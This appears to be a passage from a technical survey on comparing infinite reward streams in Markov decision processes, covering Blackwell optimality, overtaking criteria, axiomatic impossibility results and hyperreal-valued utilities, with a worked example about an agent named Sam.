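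### What an average ignores

The main objection to average reward is that no finite number of rewards can affect it, however large they are. In an example from Jonsson, an agent chooses at the first step between two streams:

2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

Both have an average of 1 for any c, so an agent that cares only about the average is indifferent between them, even if c is a gain or loss of a million.

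Researchers usually compare policies with the same average by a second number, the bias. If a stationary policy in a finite MDP has average reward a and bias b, its discounted sum is close to a/(1 − g) + b when the discount factor g is close to 1. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines the best possible bias in the same way, as the limit of V − A/(1 − g) as g tends to 1, where V is the best discounted sum and A is the best average reward.

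The discounted sum of the first stream is 2/(1 − g²). Subtracting 1/(1 − g) leaves 1/(1 + g), which tends to 1/2 as g tends to 1. The same calculation for the second stream gives c − 1/(1 + g), which tends to c − 1/2. The second stream is therefore better if c is greater than 1, so the agent no longer ignores a reward of a million.

Two policies can also have the same average and the same bias. A single reward of 1 has average 0 and bias 1 whether it comes now or at the next step. Its discounted value is 1 if it comes now and g if it comes at the next step, and the difference, 1 − g, shrinks to zero as g approaches 1. One can therefore compare policies by average first, then by bias, then by the coefficients of 1 − g, (1 − g)² and so on in their discounted values.

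This answers the objection only for policies whose averages are equal. A stream of 1 at every step still ranks above a million now followed by 0.99 at every step, although the first stream's running total takes 100 million steps to catch up. If an agent will run forever and all steps count equally, this ranking seems right. If its designers expect to switch it off after a million steps, they should use a finite horizon.

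### Blackwell optimality

Comparing all the terms in order is equivalent to finding which policy has the higher discounted sum for every g close enough to 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. Such a policy has the best average and, among policies with that average, the best bias. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes these policies as optimal at every order.

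In 1962, David Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik summarize a proof in two steps.

1. The discounted values of a stationary policy solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on g. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in g. Two such ratios are either always equal or equal for only finitely many values of g.
2. There are finitely many states and finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a last value of g below 1 at which any two of them change places. A policy that is optimal for some g beyond this point stays optimal all the way to 1.

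So the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. Sam has four deterministic stationary policies, since the choice can depend on whether Sam is healthy. Three of them are each best for some discount factor.

| Discount factor | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5/11 ≈ 0.455 | Always party | 4 |
| Between 5/11 and 30/31 | Party when healthy, relax when sick | 6.25 |
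| Above 30/31 ≈ 0.968 | Always relax | 6.36 |

Always relaxing is therefore Blackwell optimal, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would still party when healthy.

The theorem can fail in infinite problems. In the waiting example, where first acting at step k earns 1 − 1/k, the best plan under discounting is to act at about step 1/√(1 − g). That step is about 100 for g = 0.9999 and grows without limit as g tends to 1, so no plan is optimal for every g close enough to 1.

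Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024) extend part of the theorem to risk-sensitive agents in *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control*. The best discounted policy for such an agent usually changes over time. They make assumptions under which the effect of the starting state fades. They then prove that the policy's rule for any given step, if used at every step, gives the best long-run risk-adjusted average once g is close enough to 1.

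### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

Designers who want a Blackwell-optimal policy can solve an ordinary discounted problem if they know a large enough g. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every optimal policy for the discounted problem is also Blackwell optimal. For Sam, this threshold is 30/31.

Even if the Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for a given g, an algorithm run at that g may return another policy that ties with it. In a simplified version of their example, an agent can either take a reward of 1 now or receive rewards of 0, 8/3 and −16/9 over three successive steps. The second option is worth 8g/3 − 16g²/9, which equals 1 at g = 3/4 and is lower for every other g. Taking 1 now is therefore optimal for every g, but an algorithm run at g = 3/4 may return the other option.

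Grand-Clément and Petrik also derived an upper bound on the threshold that makes no assumption about the structure of the MDP, apart from rational rewards and probabilities. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) gave a better one, and Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) improved it again in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. Suppose an MDP has n states, its rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in absolute value, and its transition probabilities are all multiples of 1/M. The newest result is that g is large enough if

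(1 − g)/g < 1 / (4 W Mⁿ⁻¹ C)

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounding down. For Sam, n = 2, W = 10, M = 20 and C = 3, so the right-hand side is 1/2400. The next table compares the bounds for Sam's problem.

| Source | Value of 1 − g that is small enough for Sam |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* | about 0.0000001 |
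| Allamigeon and colleagues | about 0.0004 |
| Exact threshold | about 0.03 |

The newest bound is still higher than Sam needs, but no general bound can be much lower, because Allamigeon and colleagues also construct MDPs that need an extremely large g. In one of these, restated in terms of rewards, an agent can do nothing or start an attempt, which gives it a reward of −1. The attempt succeeds only if nine steps in a row go well, each with probability 1/10. Failure sends the agent back to the start, and success gives it a reward of 1 at every later step.

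Each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a reward stream worth about 1/(1 − g), so trying is worthwhile only if 1 − g is below about one billionth. The Blackwell-optimal policy is to keep trying until an attempt succeeds, which takes a billion attempts on average. The reward lost on these attempts doesn't affect the long-run average, since the agent is certain to succeed eventually.

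Such extreme thresholds for the average arise only in problems that involve chance. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, Zwick and Paterson showed in 1996 that in deterministic problems, 1/(1 − g) never has to exceed 8Wn³ to get the best average. With ten states and W = 1, this bound is 8,000, so g = 0.9999 is enough.

A discount factor very close to 1 also makes computation harder. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the number of iterations of a standard algorithm grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − g), and that for some methods of learning an unknown environment, the number of samples needed grows with the cube of 1/(1 − g). Raising g from 0.95 to 0.995 can therefore require a thousand times as much data. When the MDP is known, linear programming scales better because its running time depends on the number of digits in 1 − g.

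Rounding errors are also a problem. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that with finite precision, using a discount factor too close to 1 may in effect optimize only the average or the bias and miss the later terms. If Sam's problem had ten states, with the same W and M, the newest general bound would require 1 − g to be about 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the smallest gap below 1 that standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent.

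Designers can avoid choosing g by comparing the average, the bias and the later terms directly. Arthur Veinott showed in 1969 that in an MDP with n states, the first n of these terms are enough to find a Blackwell-optimal policy. Sam's problem has two states, so it needs only the average and the bias.

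## Ranking reward streams without adding them up

To choose between two policies, an agent only needs to know which is better, not how much each is worth. Sam's total reward is infinite either way, but relaxing is ahead of partying from the sixth weekend onwards, which is a good reason to relax. Economists and operations researchers have built several rankings of reward streams from comparisons like this one. Only some of them can compare any two stationary policies in a finite MDP, and nobody can write down a ranking that provably compares every pair of streams, treats all times equally and counts every improvement.

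### Overtaking and two refinements

Let x and y be streams of bounded rewards, or of expected rewards if the environment involves chance. After n steps, the lead of x over y is

Dₙ = (x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂) + … + (xₙ − yₙ)

Each rule in the table uses a lower limit, the lowest level that a quantity keeps returning to or approaching. Stream x is at least as good as y if and only if this lower limit is zero or more. If neither stream is at least as good as the other, the rule leaves them unranked.

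| Rule | Quantity | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Dₙ | n grows |
| Average overtaking | (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)/n | n grows |
| 1-optimality | (x₁ − y₁) + g(x₂ − y₂) + g²(x₃ − y₃) + … | g tends to 1 |

The rules differ in Jonsson's example from the previous section, where an agent chooses between x = 2, 0, 2, 0, … and y = c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. Stream x leads y by 2 − c after an odd number of steps and by −c after an even number.

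| c | Lead of x | Better by overtaking | Better by average overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5, … | x | x |
| 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, … | Unranked | x |
| 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1, … | Unranked | Tie |
| 1.5 | 0.5, −1.5, 0.5, −1.5, … | Unranked | y |
| 2.5 | −0.5, −2.5, −0.5, −2.5, … | y | y |

When c is between 0 and 2, the lead switches between the streams at every step, so neither stream overtakes the other and no policy is best. The average of the leads tends to 1 − c, so x is better by average overtaking exactly when c is below 1. The discounted sum of the differences is 2/(1 + g) − c, which also tends to 1 − c as g tends to 1, so 1-optimality ranks the streams the same way.

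Average overtaking and 1-optimality give the same best policies in finite MDPs. For stationary policies, both rules amount to comparing average rewards first and biases second. Neither uses the later terms that matter for Blackwell optimality.

Overtaking has one advantage over the other two rules. If x's lead eventually stays positive, x earns more over every sufficiently long finite life. Average overtaking doesn't guarantee this. With c = 0.5, an agent that picks x gains 1.5 if its life has an odd number of steps and loses 0.5 if the number is even. The choice is sensible if odd and even are equally likely, but not if the designers know the number will be even.

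Economists also use a slightly different version of overtaking, which requires the lead itself to be zero or more from some step on. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) attributes this version to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and the definition above to David Gale. Suppose x is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and y is the same stream one step later, 0, 1/2, 1/4, … Both streams add up to 1, but the lead of x after n steps is 1/2ⁿ, which is always positive, so x is better by von Weizsäcker's version. They tie by Gale's version because the lead shrinks to zero.

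### Policies that no other policy overtakes

When no policy is at least as good as all the others, an agent could choose one that no other policy overtakes. In Jonsson's example with c between 0 and 2, both choices pass this weaker test. The test is not very informative, since it gives the agent no reason to prefer x even when c is 0.001.

*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) applies the weaker test to an agent that wants to reach a target state. One policy overtakes another if, from some step on, it has the higher probability of having reached the target. In one example, the agent has three actions, which reach the target with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 7/8. The table compares a policy that always takes the 1/2 action with one that repeats the cycle 0, 7/8, 0.

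| Steps taken | Reached by always using 1/2 | Reached by the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 0.984 |

The pattern continues forever, so neither policy overtakes the other, although both are certain to reach the target eventually. Always using 7/8 overtakes both.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues construct another problem in which, for every policy, there is another that overtakes it, so even the weaker test can leave the agent without a best option. But they describe the problem as very specially constructed. With transition probabilities drawn at random from a continuous distribution, one deterministic stationary policy overtakes every other stationary policy. So for goals of this kind, overtaking fails to identify a best stationary policy only when the probabilities happen to line up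 exactly.

### Five axioms

Jonsson uses five axioms for a preorder on bounded streams to defend breaking the deadlock between x and y by averaging the leads. In these axioms, (c, x) is the stream that starts with c and continues with x.

- **More is better.** Raising some rewards and lowering none makes a stream strictly better.
- **Equal treatment of times.** Swapping the rewards at two steps leaves a stream exactly as good as before.
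- **Consistency with finite truncations.** Suppose that we replace all rewards after step n with zeros in both x and y. If x is then strictly better for every large enough n, x is at least as good as y.
- **Stationarity.** As in Koopmans's theorem, putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change their order.
- **Invariance to changes of origin.** If x is at least as good as y, adding the same stream to both doesn't change this.

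Discounted sums satisfy all of these except equal treatment. Average reward fails the first, because improving finitely many rewards does not raise the average. Overtaking, average overtaking and 1-optimality satisfy all five.

Jonsson proves that, among the stationary policies of a finite MDP, any policy that is best under a ranking that satisfies the axioms is also best under average overtaking. Such a ranking may have no best policy.

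The example with c = 0.5 shows how the proof works. Let D be the stream of leads, 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, …, and suppose that y were at least as good as x.

1. The reward at each step is the change in the running total, so y − x = (0, D) − D. By invariance to changes of origin, (0, D) is then at least as good as D.
2. By stationarity, (0, 0, D) is at least as good as (0, D), and therefore at least as good as D.
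3. Since D repeats every two steps, it differs from (0, 0, D) only in the first two rewards, which are 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 0 and 0.
4. Equal treatment and invariance together let us move part of a reward from one step to another. Moving the −0.5 to the first step turns D into an equally good stream that starts 1, 0 and is otherwise the same. This is an improvement on (0, 0, D), so D is strictly better, which contradicts step 2.

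So y can't be at least as good as x. The same argument works whenever the leads are periodic with a positive average. In a finite MDP, two stationary policies with the same average reward produce leads that approach a periodic pattern, and consistency with finite truncations extends the argument to these leads. If the policies' average rewards differ, the one with the higher average eventually takes a permanent lead, so it is strictly better by the axioms.

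The argument rules out y being better than x but doesn't establish that x is at least as good as y, because the axioms allow a ranking to leave the pair unranked, as overtaking does. Jonsson closes this gap with two more requirements. The ranking must compare every pair of streams that stationary policies in finite MDPs can produce, and it must satisfy a continuity condition. On these streams, average overtaking is the only ranking that meets all seven requirements.

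The fifth axiom is the easiest to reject. It excludes any special concern for the worst step. An agent that cares only about its lowest reward prefers 2, 2, 2, … to 1, 5, 5, …. Adding 4 to the first reward of each stream gives 6, 2, 2, … and 5, 5, 5, …, which reverses the agent's preference and so violates the axiom. This is a serious objection to the axiom if the steps are generations and the ranking is supposed to reflect a concern for equality, but it is no objection if rewards already measure everything the agent values and it wants the largest total.

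### The price of a delay

Jonsson and Voorneveld derive almost the same ranking from an axiom about delays. Their ranking, which they call limit-discounted utilitarianism, is 1-optimality applied to the welfare of successive generations. Under the axiom, called the compensation principle, a stream x that has an average is exactly as good as the stream that starts with this average and continues with x. A single reward of 1/2 therefore makes up for delaying the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … by one step.

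Given the compensation principle, only two of the five axioms are needed: more is better, and invariance to changes of origin. Suppose the stream of leads D is bounded and has an average d. By invariance, x is at least as good as y if and only if D is at least as good as (0, D). By the compensation principle, D is exactly as good as (d, D). Since more is better, (d, D) is at least as good as (0, D) if and only if d is zero or more. So x is at least as good as y if and only if d is zero or more, which is the average overtaking rule. Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that these three axioms determine the ranking of any two streams whose difference is eventually periodic or has a finite sum.

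All three rules rank the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Some economists object that both contain the same rewards in a different order, so equal treatment should make them equally good. The informal overview *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* distinguishes a finite version of equal treatment, which covers reorderings of finitely many steps, from an infinite version, which covers all reorderings. Turning one stream into the other requires infinitely many swaps, so only the infinite version makes them equal.

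The infinite version conflicts with the view that more reward is better. It would make 1, 0, 1, 0, … exactly as good as 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, …, because each contains infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, even though the second stream is higher at steps 2, 6, 10, … and never lower.

Even an exception that treats only the two alternating streams as equally good conflicts with stationarity. Let x be 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so that the other stream is (0, x). If the two were equally good, stationarity would keep them equally good after a 1 is put in front of both, so (1, x) would be as good as (1, 0, x), which is x. Then (1, x) would also be as good as (0, x), although its first reward is higher and the rest are the same. The remaining results therefore use only the finite version of equal treatment.

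### Pairs that stay unranked

Average overtaking and 1-optimality can also fail to rank two streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld adapt an example from Bishop and colleagues that compares a single reward of r with a stream of rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The stream's running total is 0 from step k! to step 2k! − 1 for every whole number k, and 1 at all other steps. For instance, it is 0 from step 24 to step 47, and then 1 until step 119.

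The average of the running totals swings forever between about 1/2 and 1. As g tends to 1, the discounted sum swings between about 3/4 and 1. If r is 0.8, neither average overtaking nor 1-optimality ranks the two streams. If r is 0.6, 1-optimality ranks the swinging stream higher, but average overtaking still doesn't rank them.

Average overtaking never reverses a strict preference by overtaking, but it can turn one into a tie. Suppose a stream gives a reward of 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and compare it with the same stream delayed by one step. The earlier stream's total reward so far is ahead by 1 at each of these steps and equal at all others, so it is better by overtaking. Its average lead tends to zero, so the two are equally good by average overtaking.

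### What equal treatment and improvement exclude

Several theorems show how far these rankings can be extended toward comparing all bounded streams if they must treat times equally and count every improvement. The table shows the effect of adding another requirement to these two.

| Further requirement | Can a ranking meet it? |
|---|---|
| Small changes at every step never reverse a strict preference (continuity) | No |
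| A real number for each stream represents the ranking | No |
| The ranking compares every pair of streams (completeness) | Yes, given the axiom of choice |
| The ranking is complete and has an explicit definition that provably works | No |

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied continuity under two measures of how close streams are. Under the first, which is similar to the one used earlier for histories, streams are close if they nearly agree for a long time. Equal treatment then makes even a single reward of 1 worthless, as the section on continuity showed. The second measures the distance between two streams by their largest difference at any one step. Moving a reward of 1 further into the future no longer brings a stream closer to all zeros, so the earlier proof fails. But Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*,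 reports that the theorem still holds and that Diamond credited it to Menahem Yaari.

One short proof uses a stream x that lists every fraction from 0 to 1 once, starting with 0. For any n, we can reorder the rewards 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 so that the step that had 0 gets 1 and each of the other steps involved loses 1/n. Only finitely many rewards move, so the new stream is exactly as good as x. As n grows, the losses shrink to zero, so the new streams approach a stream y that starts with 1 and otherwise equals x. By continuity, x is at least as good as y. But y has a higher first reward and the same rewards everywhere else, so it must be strictly better than x, which is a contradiction.

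This proof doesn't assume completeness, so it rules out continuity in this sense for incomplete rankings too. It doesn't rule out Jonsson's continuity condition, because he can measure distance by summing the differences over all steps. The new streams have n losses of 1/n each, so their distance from y is always 1 and they don't converge to y.

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved, without assuming continuity, that no real-valued utility can represent a ranking that treats all times equally and counts every improvement. Such a ranking has too many strict preferences to fit on the number line.

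To see this, number the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let L(p) be the stream that pays 1 at step n if qₙ is below p, and 0 otherwise. Let H(p) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to 1. H(p) is better than L(p), so any utility must assign it a higher value, which leaves a gap between the two values. If p′ is larger than p, L(p′) pays 1 at infinitely many additional steps. Moving the extra 1 in H(p) to one of these steps shows that L(p′) is better than H(p), so the gaps for different values of p never overlap. Each gap would then contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers p than fractions, so no such utility exists.

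*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends this result and proves that no real-valued function preserves von Weizsäcker's overtaking ranking. The theorem rules out a utility function but not a complete ranking, and an agent can choose from a ranking without assigning each option a single number. For example, it can use two numbers per option, comparing averages first and then biases if the averages are equal.

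### Complete rankings that nobody can describe

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking of all streams can treat times equally and count every improvement. Zame (2007) outlines the argument in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* The argument starts with a partial ranking, in which one stream beats another if reordering finitely many of its rewards makes it an improvement on the other. This ranking has both properties but leaves many pairs unranked. A general theorem extends any such ranking to a complete one.

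The general theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which allows picking one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. Svensson's proof therefore gives no way to tell which of two particular streams is better.

Zame proves that no other method can avoid this problem. His argument is simplest when every reward is 0 or 1. Suppose a complete ranking treats all times equally and counts every improvement, and suppose a separate toss of a fair coin determines each reward in two streams.

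1. Assume that "the first stream is better" has a probability. Reordering finitely many tosses never affects whether this event happens. By a standard theorem, its probability is then either 0 or 1.
2. By symmetry, "the second stream is better" has the same probability. Both can't be 1, so both are 0, and the two streams tie with probability 1.
3. There must then be some stream z that ties with almost every stream. Change the first reward of each of these streams from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The coin is fair, so the changed streams also have total probability 1.
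4. Each change makes a stream strictly better or strictly worse, so none of the changed streams ties with z. Two sets that don't overlap would then both have probability 1, which is impossible.

The event in step 1 therefore has no probability, which makes it a non-measurable set. In 1970, Robert Solovay showed that if the axiom of choice is replaced with a weak form of it, the standard axioms of set theory can't prove that non-measurable sets of real numbers exist. So these weaker axioms can't prove that a complete ranking of the required kind exists, although they are enough for almost all of classical analysis and formal economics.

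Zame proves that nobody can define a ranking and then prove from the standard axioms, even with the axiom of choice, that it is complete, treats times equally and counts every improvement. A formula might still happen to define such a ranking.

One of Zame's other theorems is wrong. He claimed that a ranking that treats all times equally must leave almost all pairs of streams without a strict preference. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to Zame's article, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, gives a counterexample in which two streams tie only if one is a finite reordering of the other. Two random streams are almost never finite reorderings of each other, so the ranking places one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. The error doesn't affect the results about measurability and definitions, because their proofs assume that the probabilities exist.

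*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009; journal version 2010) reached a similar conclusion by a different route. An infinite set S of whole numbers cuts time into blocks. One stream gives a reward of 1 in the first block, the third block and so on, and another gives a reward of 1 in the second, the fourth and so on. A complete ranking must place one stream above the other or rank them equally.

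Removing numbers from S merges blocks and can change whether the stream of even-numbered blocks is better. If it is better, removing the smallest number in S discards the first block and renumbers the others, so the stream of odd-numbered blocks becomes better. Lauwers proves that every infinite S has an infinite subset that gives a different answer to "is the even-numbered stream better?" Sets of whole numbers that behave this way are called non-Ramsey, and proving that they exist again requires more than the weak form of the axiom of choice.

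For streams of 0s and 1s, Lauwers's theorem needs a weaker assumption than Zame's, namely that raising the reward at infinitely many steps makes a stream better. If a stream only has to rank higher when the reward is raised at every step, and rewards are whole numbers from 0 upwards, we can construct an explicit complete ranking by comparing the lowest reward in each stream. But this ranking is unattractive because it treats 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, … as equally good.

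In the later survey, Lauwers concludes that an explicit ranking can have at most two of three properties. Each row of the table shows a case where one of the three is missing.

| Property given up | Example of an explicit ranking |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment of times | Discounted sum |
| Counting every improvement | Lower limit of the average reward |
| Completeness | Average overtaking |

Lauwers recommends giving up completeness, arguing that a ranking nobody can describe has no place in a debate about what to do. In *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) survey the alternatives, including rankings that use infinite numbers, which the next section examines.

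### Which streams does an agent need to compare?

An incomplete ranking is harmless if an agent never has to choose between streams that the ranking can't compare. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, defends limit-discounted utilitarianism on the grounds that a person may have only finitely many possible states in any period, perhaps because a brain has finitely many neurons. If so, streams from finite MDPs might be the only ones that matter in practice, and Jonsson's ranking compares any two of them that come from stationary policies.

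A policy that depends on time can produce unranked streams even in an MDP with one state, since actions with rewards of −1, 0 and 1 can produce the swinging stream described above. But every finite MDP has a stationary policy that is at least as good, by average overtaking, as every policy that depends on time and state. An agent that wants only the best policy can therefore consider only stationary policies and ignore unranked pairs among the other policies.

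The assumption of a known, finite MDP is harder to defend. An agent that is still learning about its environment must track its evidence, and its full history never repeats. A short program can generate the swinging stream, so a universal prior gives it nonzero probability. The post raises two related worries: we may change our minds about how valuable a state is, and there is always some chance that the MDP model is wrong.

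A commenter raised a different objection, that discounting gives an agent an effective horizon, so a tiny loss before the horizon could outweigh enormous gains after it. This is correct for any fixed discount factor, but limit-discounted utilitarianism lets the factor tend to 1, which pushes the horizon back without limit. Suppose that losing 1 now brings a gain of 0.001 at every step from step 1,001 onwards. With discount factor g, the gains are worth 0.001 × g¹⁰⁰⁰/(1 − g). This is practically zero at g = 0.95, but it exceeds 1 once g is above about 0.9994 and then grows without limit. The sacrifice is therefore worthwhile, which is in substance what the author replied.

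Another commenter pointed out that the method depends on the order of the rewards. A single agent's rewards have a natural order, but this dependence would be a serious problem for adding up the welfare of infinitely many people who live at the same time, because they have no such order.

The author also hoped that some similar rule could compare any two streams that programs can generate. A commenter tried to refute this with a program that predicts how a comparison algorithm will rank its stream. If the algorithm ranks the stream above the constant stream 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …, the program outputs 0 forever, and otherwise it outputs 1 forever. The author objected that the same argument would seem to show that no algorithm can compare two fractions. The argument has a gap because the algorithm may need the program's first reward before it can answer, while the program needs the answer before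 it can output any reward. In that case the program never generates a stream, so the algorithm has not misranked one.

But the conclusion is true for any algorithm that has to decide whether one stream is at least as good as another. For any computer program P, there is a stream that has reward 1 at the step when P finishes and 0 at every other step. Another program can generate this stream by running P one step at a time. If more reward is better, the stream of all zeros is at least as good as this one if and only if P never finishes. An algorithm that could always make the comparison would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This argument applies to both discounted sums and average overtaking, so it gives no reason to prefer either. In a finite MDP with known, rational rewards and probabilities, a program can compare stationary policies exactly by solving linear equations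 for their averages and biases.

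## Infinite numbers as utilities

No real-valued utility can rank all reward streams while treating all times equally and counting every improvement. This result applies only to real numbers, so a larger number system might avoid it. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses such a system to give most endless streams an infinite value that still changes when a single reward changes.

### Why one infinity is not enough

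The simplest system with infinite values is the extended reals, the real numbers together with +∞ and −∞. Any sum that grows without limit has the value +∞, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2 + 2 + 2 + … are equal. Adding 1 to ∞ leaves it unchanged, so ∞ − ∞ is left undefined. If it were 0, subtracting ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would give 1 = 0.

Infinite utilities cause further problems when outcomes are uncertain. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) compare three coin tosses that all give a utility of ∞ for heads but give 10,000, 0 or −10,000 for tails. All three have expected utility ∞, although the first is clearly the best. If heads has a utility of ∞ and tails has a utility of −∞, the expected utility is undefined even when the coin lands heads 90% of the time.

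The infinite numbers of set theory don't help as utilities. Cardinal numbers measure how many members a set has, and adding 1 to an infinite cardinal or doubling it leaves it unchanged. Ordinal numbers describe positions in a sequence, and the first position after all the finite ones is ω (omega). ω + 1 is larger than ω, but 1 + ω equals ω, because adding an item to the front of an endless list leaves the same kind of list. An extra reward at the start would therefore not change the total. The ordinal sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is also ω, the same as 1 + 1 + 1 + ….

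Chen and Rubio conclude that infinite utilities need ordinary arithmetic, in which the order of adding two numbers doesn't matter and one can subtract any number and divide by any number except zero.

### Building the hyperreal numbers

The hyperreal numbers include infinite numbers that can be added, multiplied and divided like real numbers. Each hyperreal is represented by an infinite sequence of real numbers. The real number 5 is represented by 5, 5, 5, …, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number written ω, which is not the ordinal ω. Arithmetic works position by position, so ω + 5 is 6, 7, 8, …, 2ω is 2, 4, 6, …, and 1/ω is 1, 1/2, 1/3, ….

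Comparisons also work position by position, but the positions may disagree. The sequence 3, 3, 3, … is larger than 1, 2, 3, … at the first two positions and smaller from the fourth onwards. Alexander and Pedersen, in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rule for settling these disagreements by comparing it to an election with infinitely many voters. Each position votes on a statement such as "the first number is larger", and the statement is true if the positions that vote for it form a majority. Majorities must satisfy four rules.

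- For any set of positions, either the set or its complement is a majority, but not both.
- Adding positions to a majority leaves it a majority.
- The positions that two majorities have in common also form a majority.
- Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is a majority.

The third rule is false in ordinary elections, where two majorities of 51% may share only 2% of the voters. It is needed to make the ordering transitive. If a is less than b at one majority of positions, and b is less than c at another, then a is less than c at every position the two majorities share, and by the third rule those positions are also a majority.

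A choice of majorities that obeys all four rules is called a free ultrafilter. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal number if they agree on a majority of positions.

By the fourth rule, ω is larger than every real number, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … eventually passes any real number. For the same reason, 1/ω is an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every positive real. The ordinary rules of algebra still apply, so ω − ω = 0 and ω + 1 is larger than ω.

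For many other sets, such as the odd-numbered positions, the rules don't determine whether the set is a majority. The proof that all these cases can be settled without contradiction uses the axiom of choice, and nobody can write down an ultrafilter that settles them.

### Adding up to ω

Ord defines the value of an endless stream as the hyperreal number that its running totals represent. This amounts to taking the formula for the total after n steps and setting n to ω. He credits Marcus Pivato with exploring the same idea in a 2008 working paper. It gives

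1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω

2 + 2 + 2 + … = 2ω

1 + 2 + 3 + … = ω(ω + 1)/2

Suppose two policies earn 1 per step, but one also earns a bonus of 3 at step 2. The running totals of the policy with the bonus are 1, 5, 6, 7, …. This sequence differs from 4, 5, 6, 7, …, which represents ω + 3, only in the first position. The policy with the bonus is therefore worth ω + 3, and the other is worth ω. Both policies have an infinite total in the extended reals and an average reward of 1, so the bonus changes neither score.

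The same method works for Sam, who chooses between parties and rest. If Sam starts healthy and always parties, the expected total after n weekends is 4n + 15(1 − 0.6ⁿ), so the policy is worth 4ω + 15, minus an infinitesimal. Always relaxing is worth about 6.36ω + 1.16. The coefficients of ω are the average rewards, and the finite parts are the biases. Relaxing is better by about 2.36ω − 13.8, which is infinite even though relaxing earns less at first.

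A stream with an ordinary finite sum keeps that value to within an infinitesimal. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1 − 1/2^ω instead of 1. Ord suggests rounding to the nearest real number when this difference is unwanted.

### Gambles and the order of addition

To value the St. Petersburg game, Ord goes through the whole numbers in increasing order and multiplies each possible prize by its probability. Only the powers of 2 are possible prizes, and each contributes 1, so the contributions are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, …. The total up to n is log₂ n, rounded down, which makes the game worth log₂ ω, rounded down. This value is infinite but smaller than every positive real multiple of ω, so the game is worth less than a one-in-a-billion chance of earning 1 per step forever.

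Adding the contributions toss by toss instead gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω, as Ord acknowledges. The two calculations differ only in the zeros they include. With infinite values, extra zeros and reordering can each change a sum of positive terms, which neither can do in ordinary mathematics.

Adding by size of prize also has a serious defect, because it can give a lower value to a game that pays more however the coin lands. Suppose every prize is raised by 1, to 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. Up to a prize of 8, the original game contributes 3, but the improved game contributes only 1.5 + 1.25 = 2.75, because its third prize is 9. The same happens at every power of 2, so if the powers of 2 form a majority, the improved game is worth slightly less than the original. Ord himself notes a related problem, that doubling every prize may not exactly double the value, and suggests integrating over probabilities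 instead.

Adding toss by toss avoids the defect, but many gambles have no natural order of outcomes. For an agent with bounded rewards, one can use the order of the time steps. The expected total reward after n steps is finite for every n, so one can calculate it and then set n to ω. This works even with a universal prior, which includes an environment that always gives a reward of 1. That environment adds the same infinite amount to every policy's value, but it no longer makes all the values equal.

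Adding up already calculated infinite values is less safe. Ord points out that 1 + 3 + 5 + … is worth ω², which also seems to be the value of a stream that gives ω at every step (ω × ω), even though every reward in the first stream is finite and therefore smaller.

The St. Petersburg game also raises a problem for any valuation. If the game is worth an infinite amount, an agent should be willing to trade a guaranteed payoff of that amount for a ticket, even though every possible prize is finite. If the game is worth a finite amount, a version that stops after enough tosses is worth more than the full game. Ord's best guess is that we should give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its outcomes.

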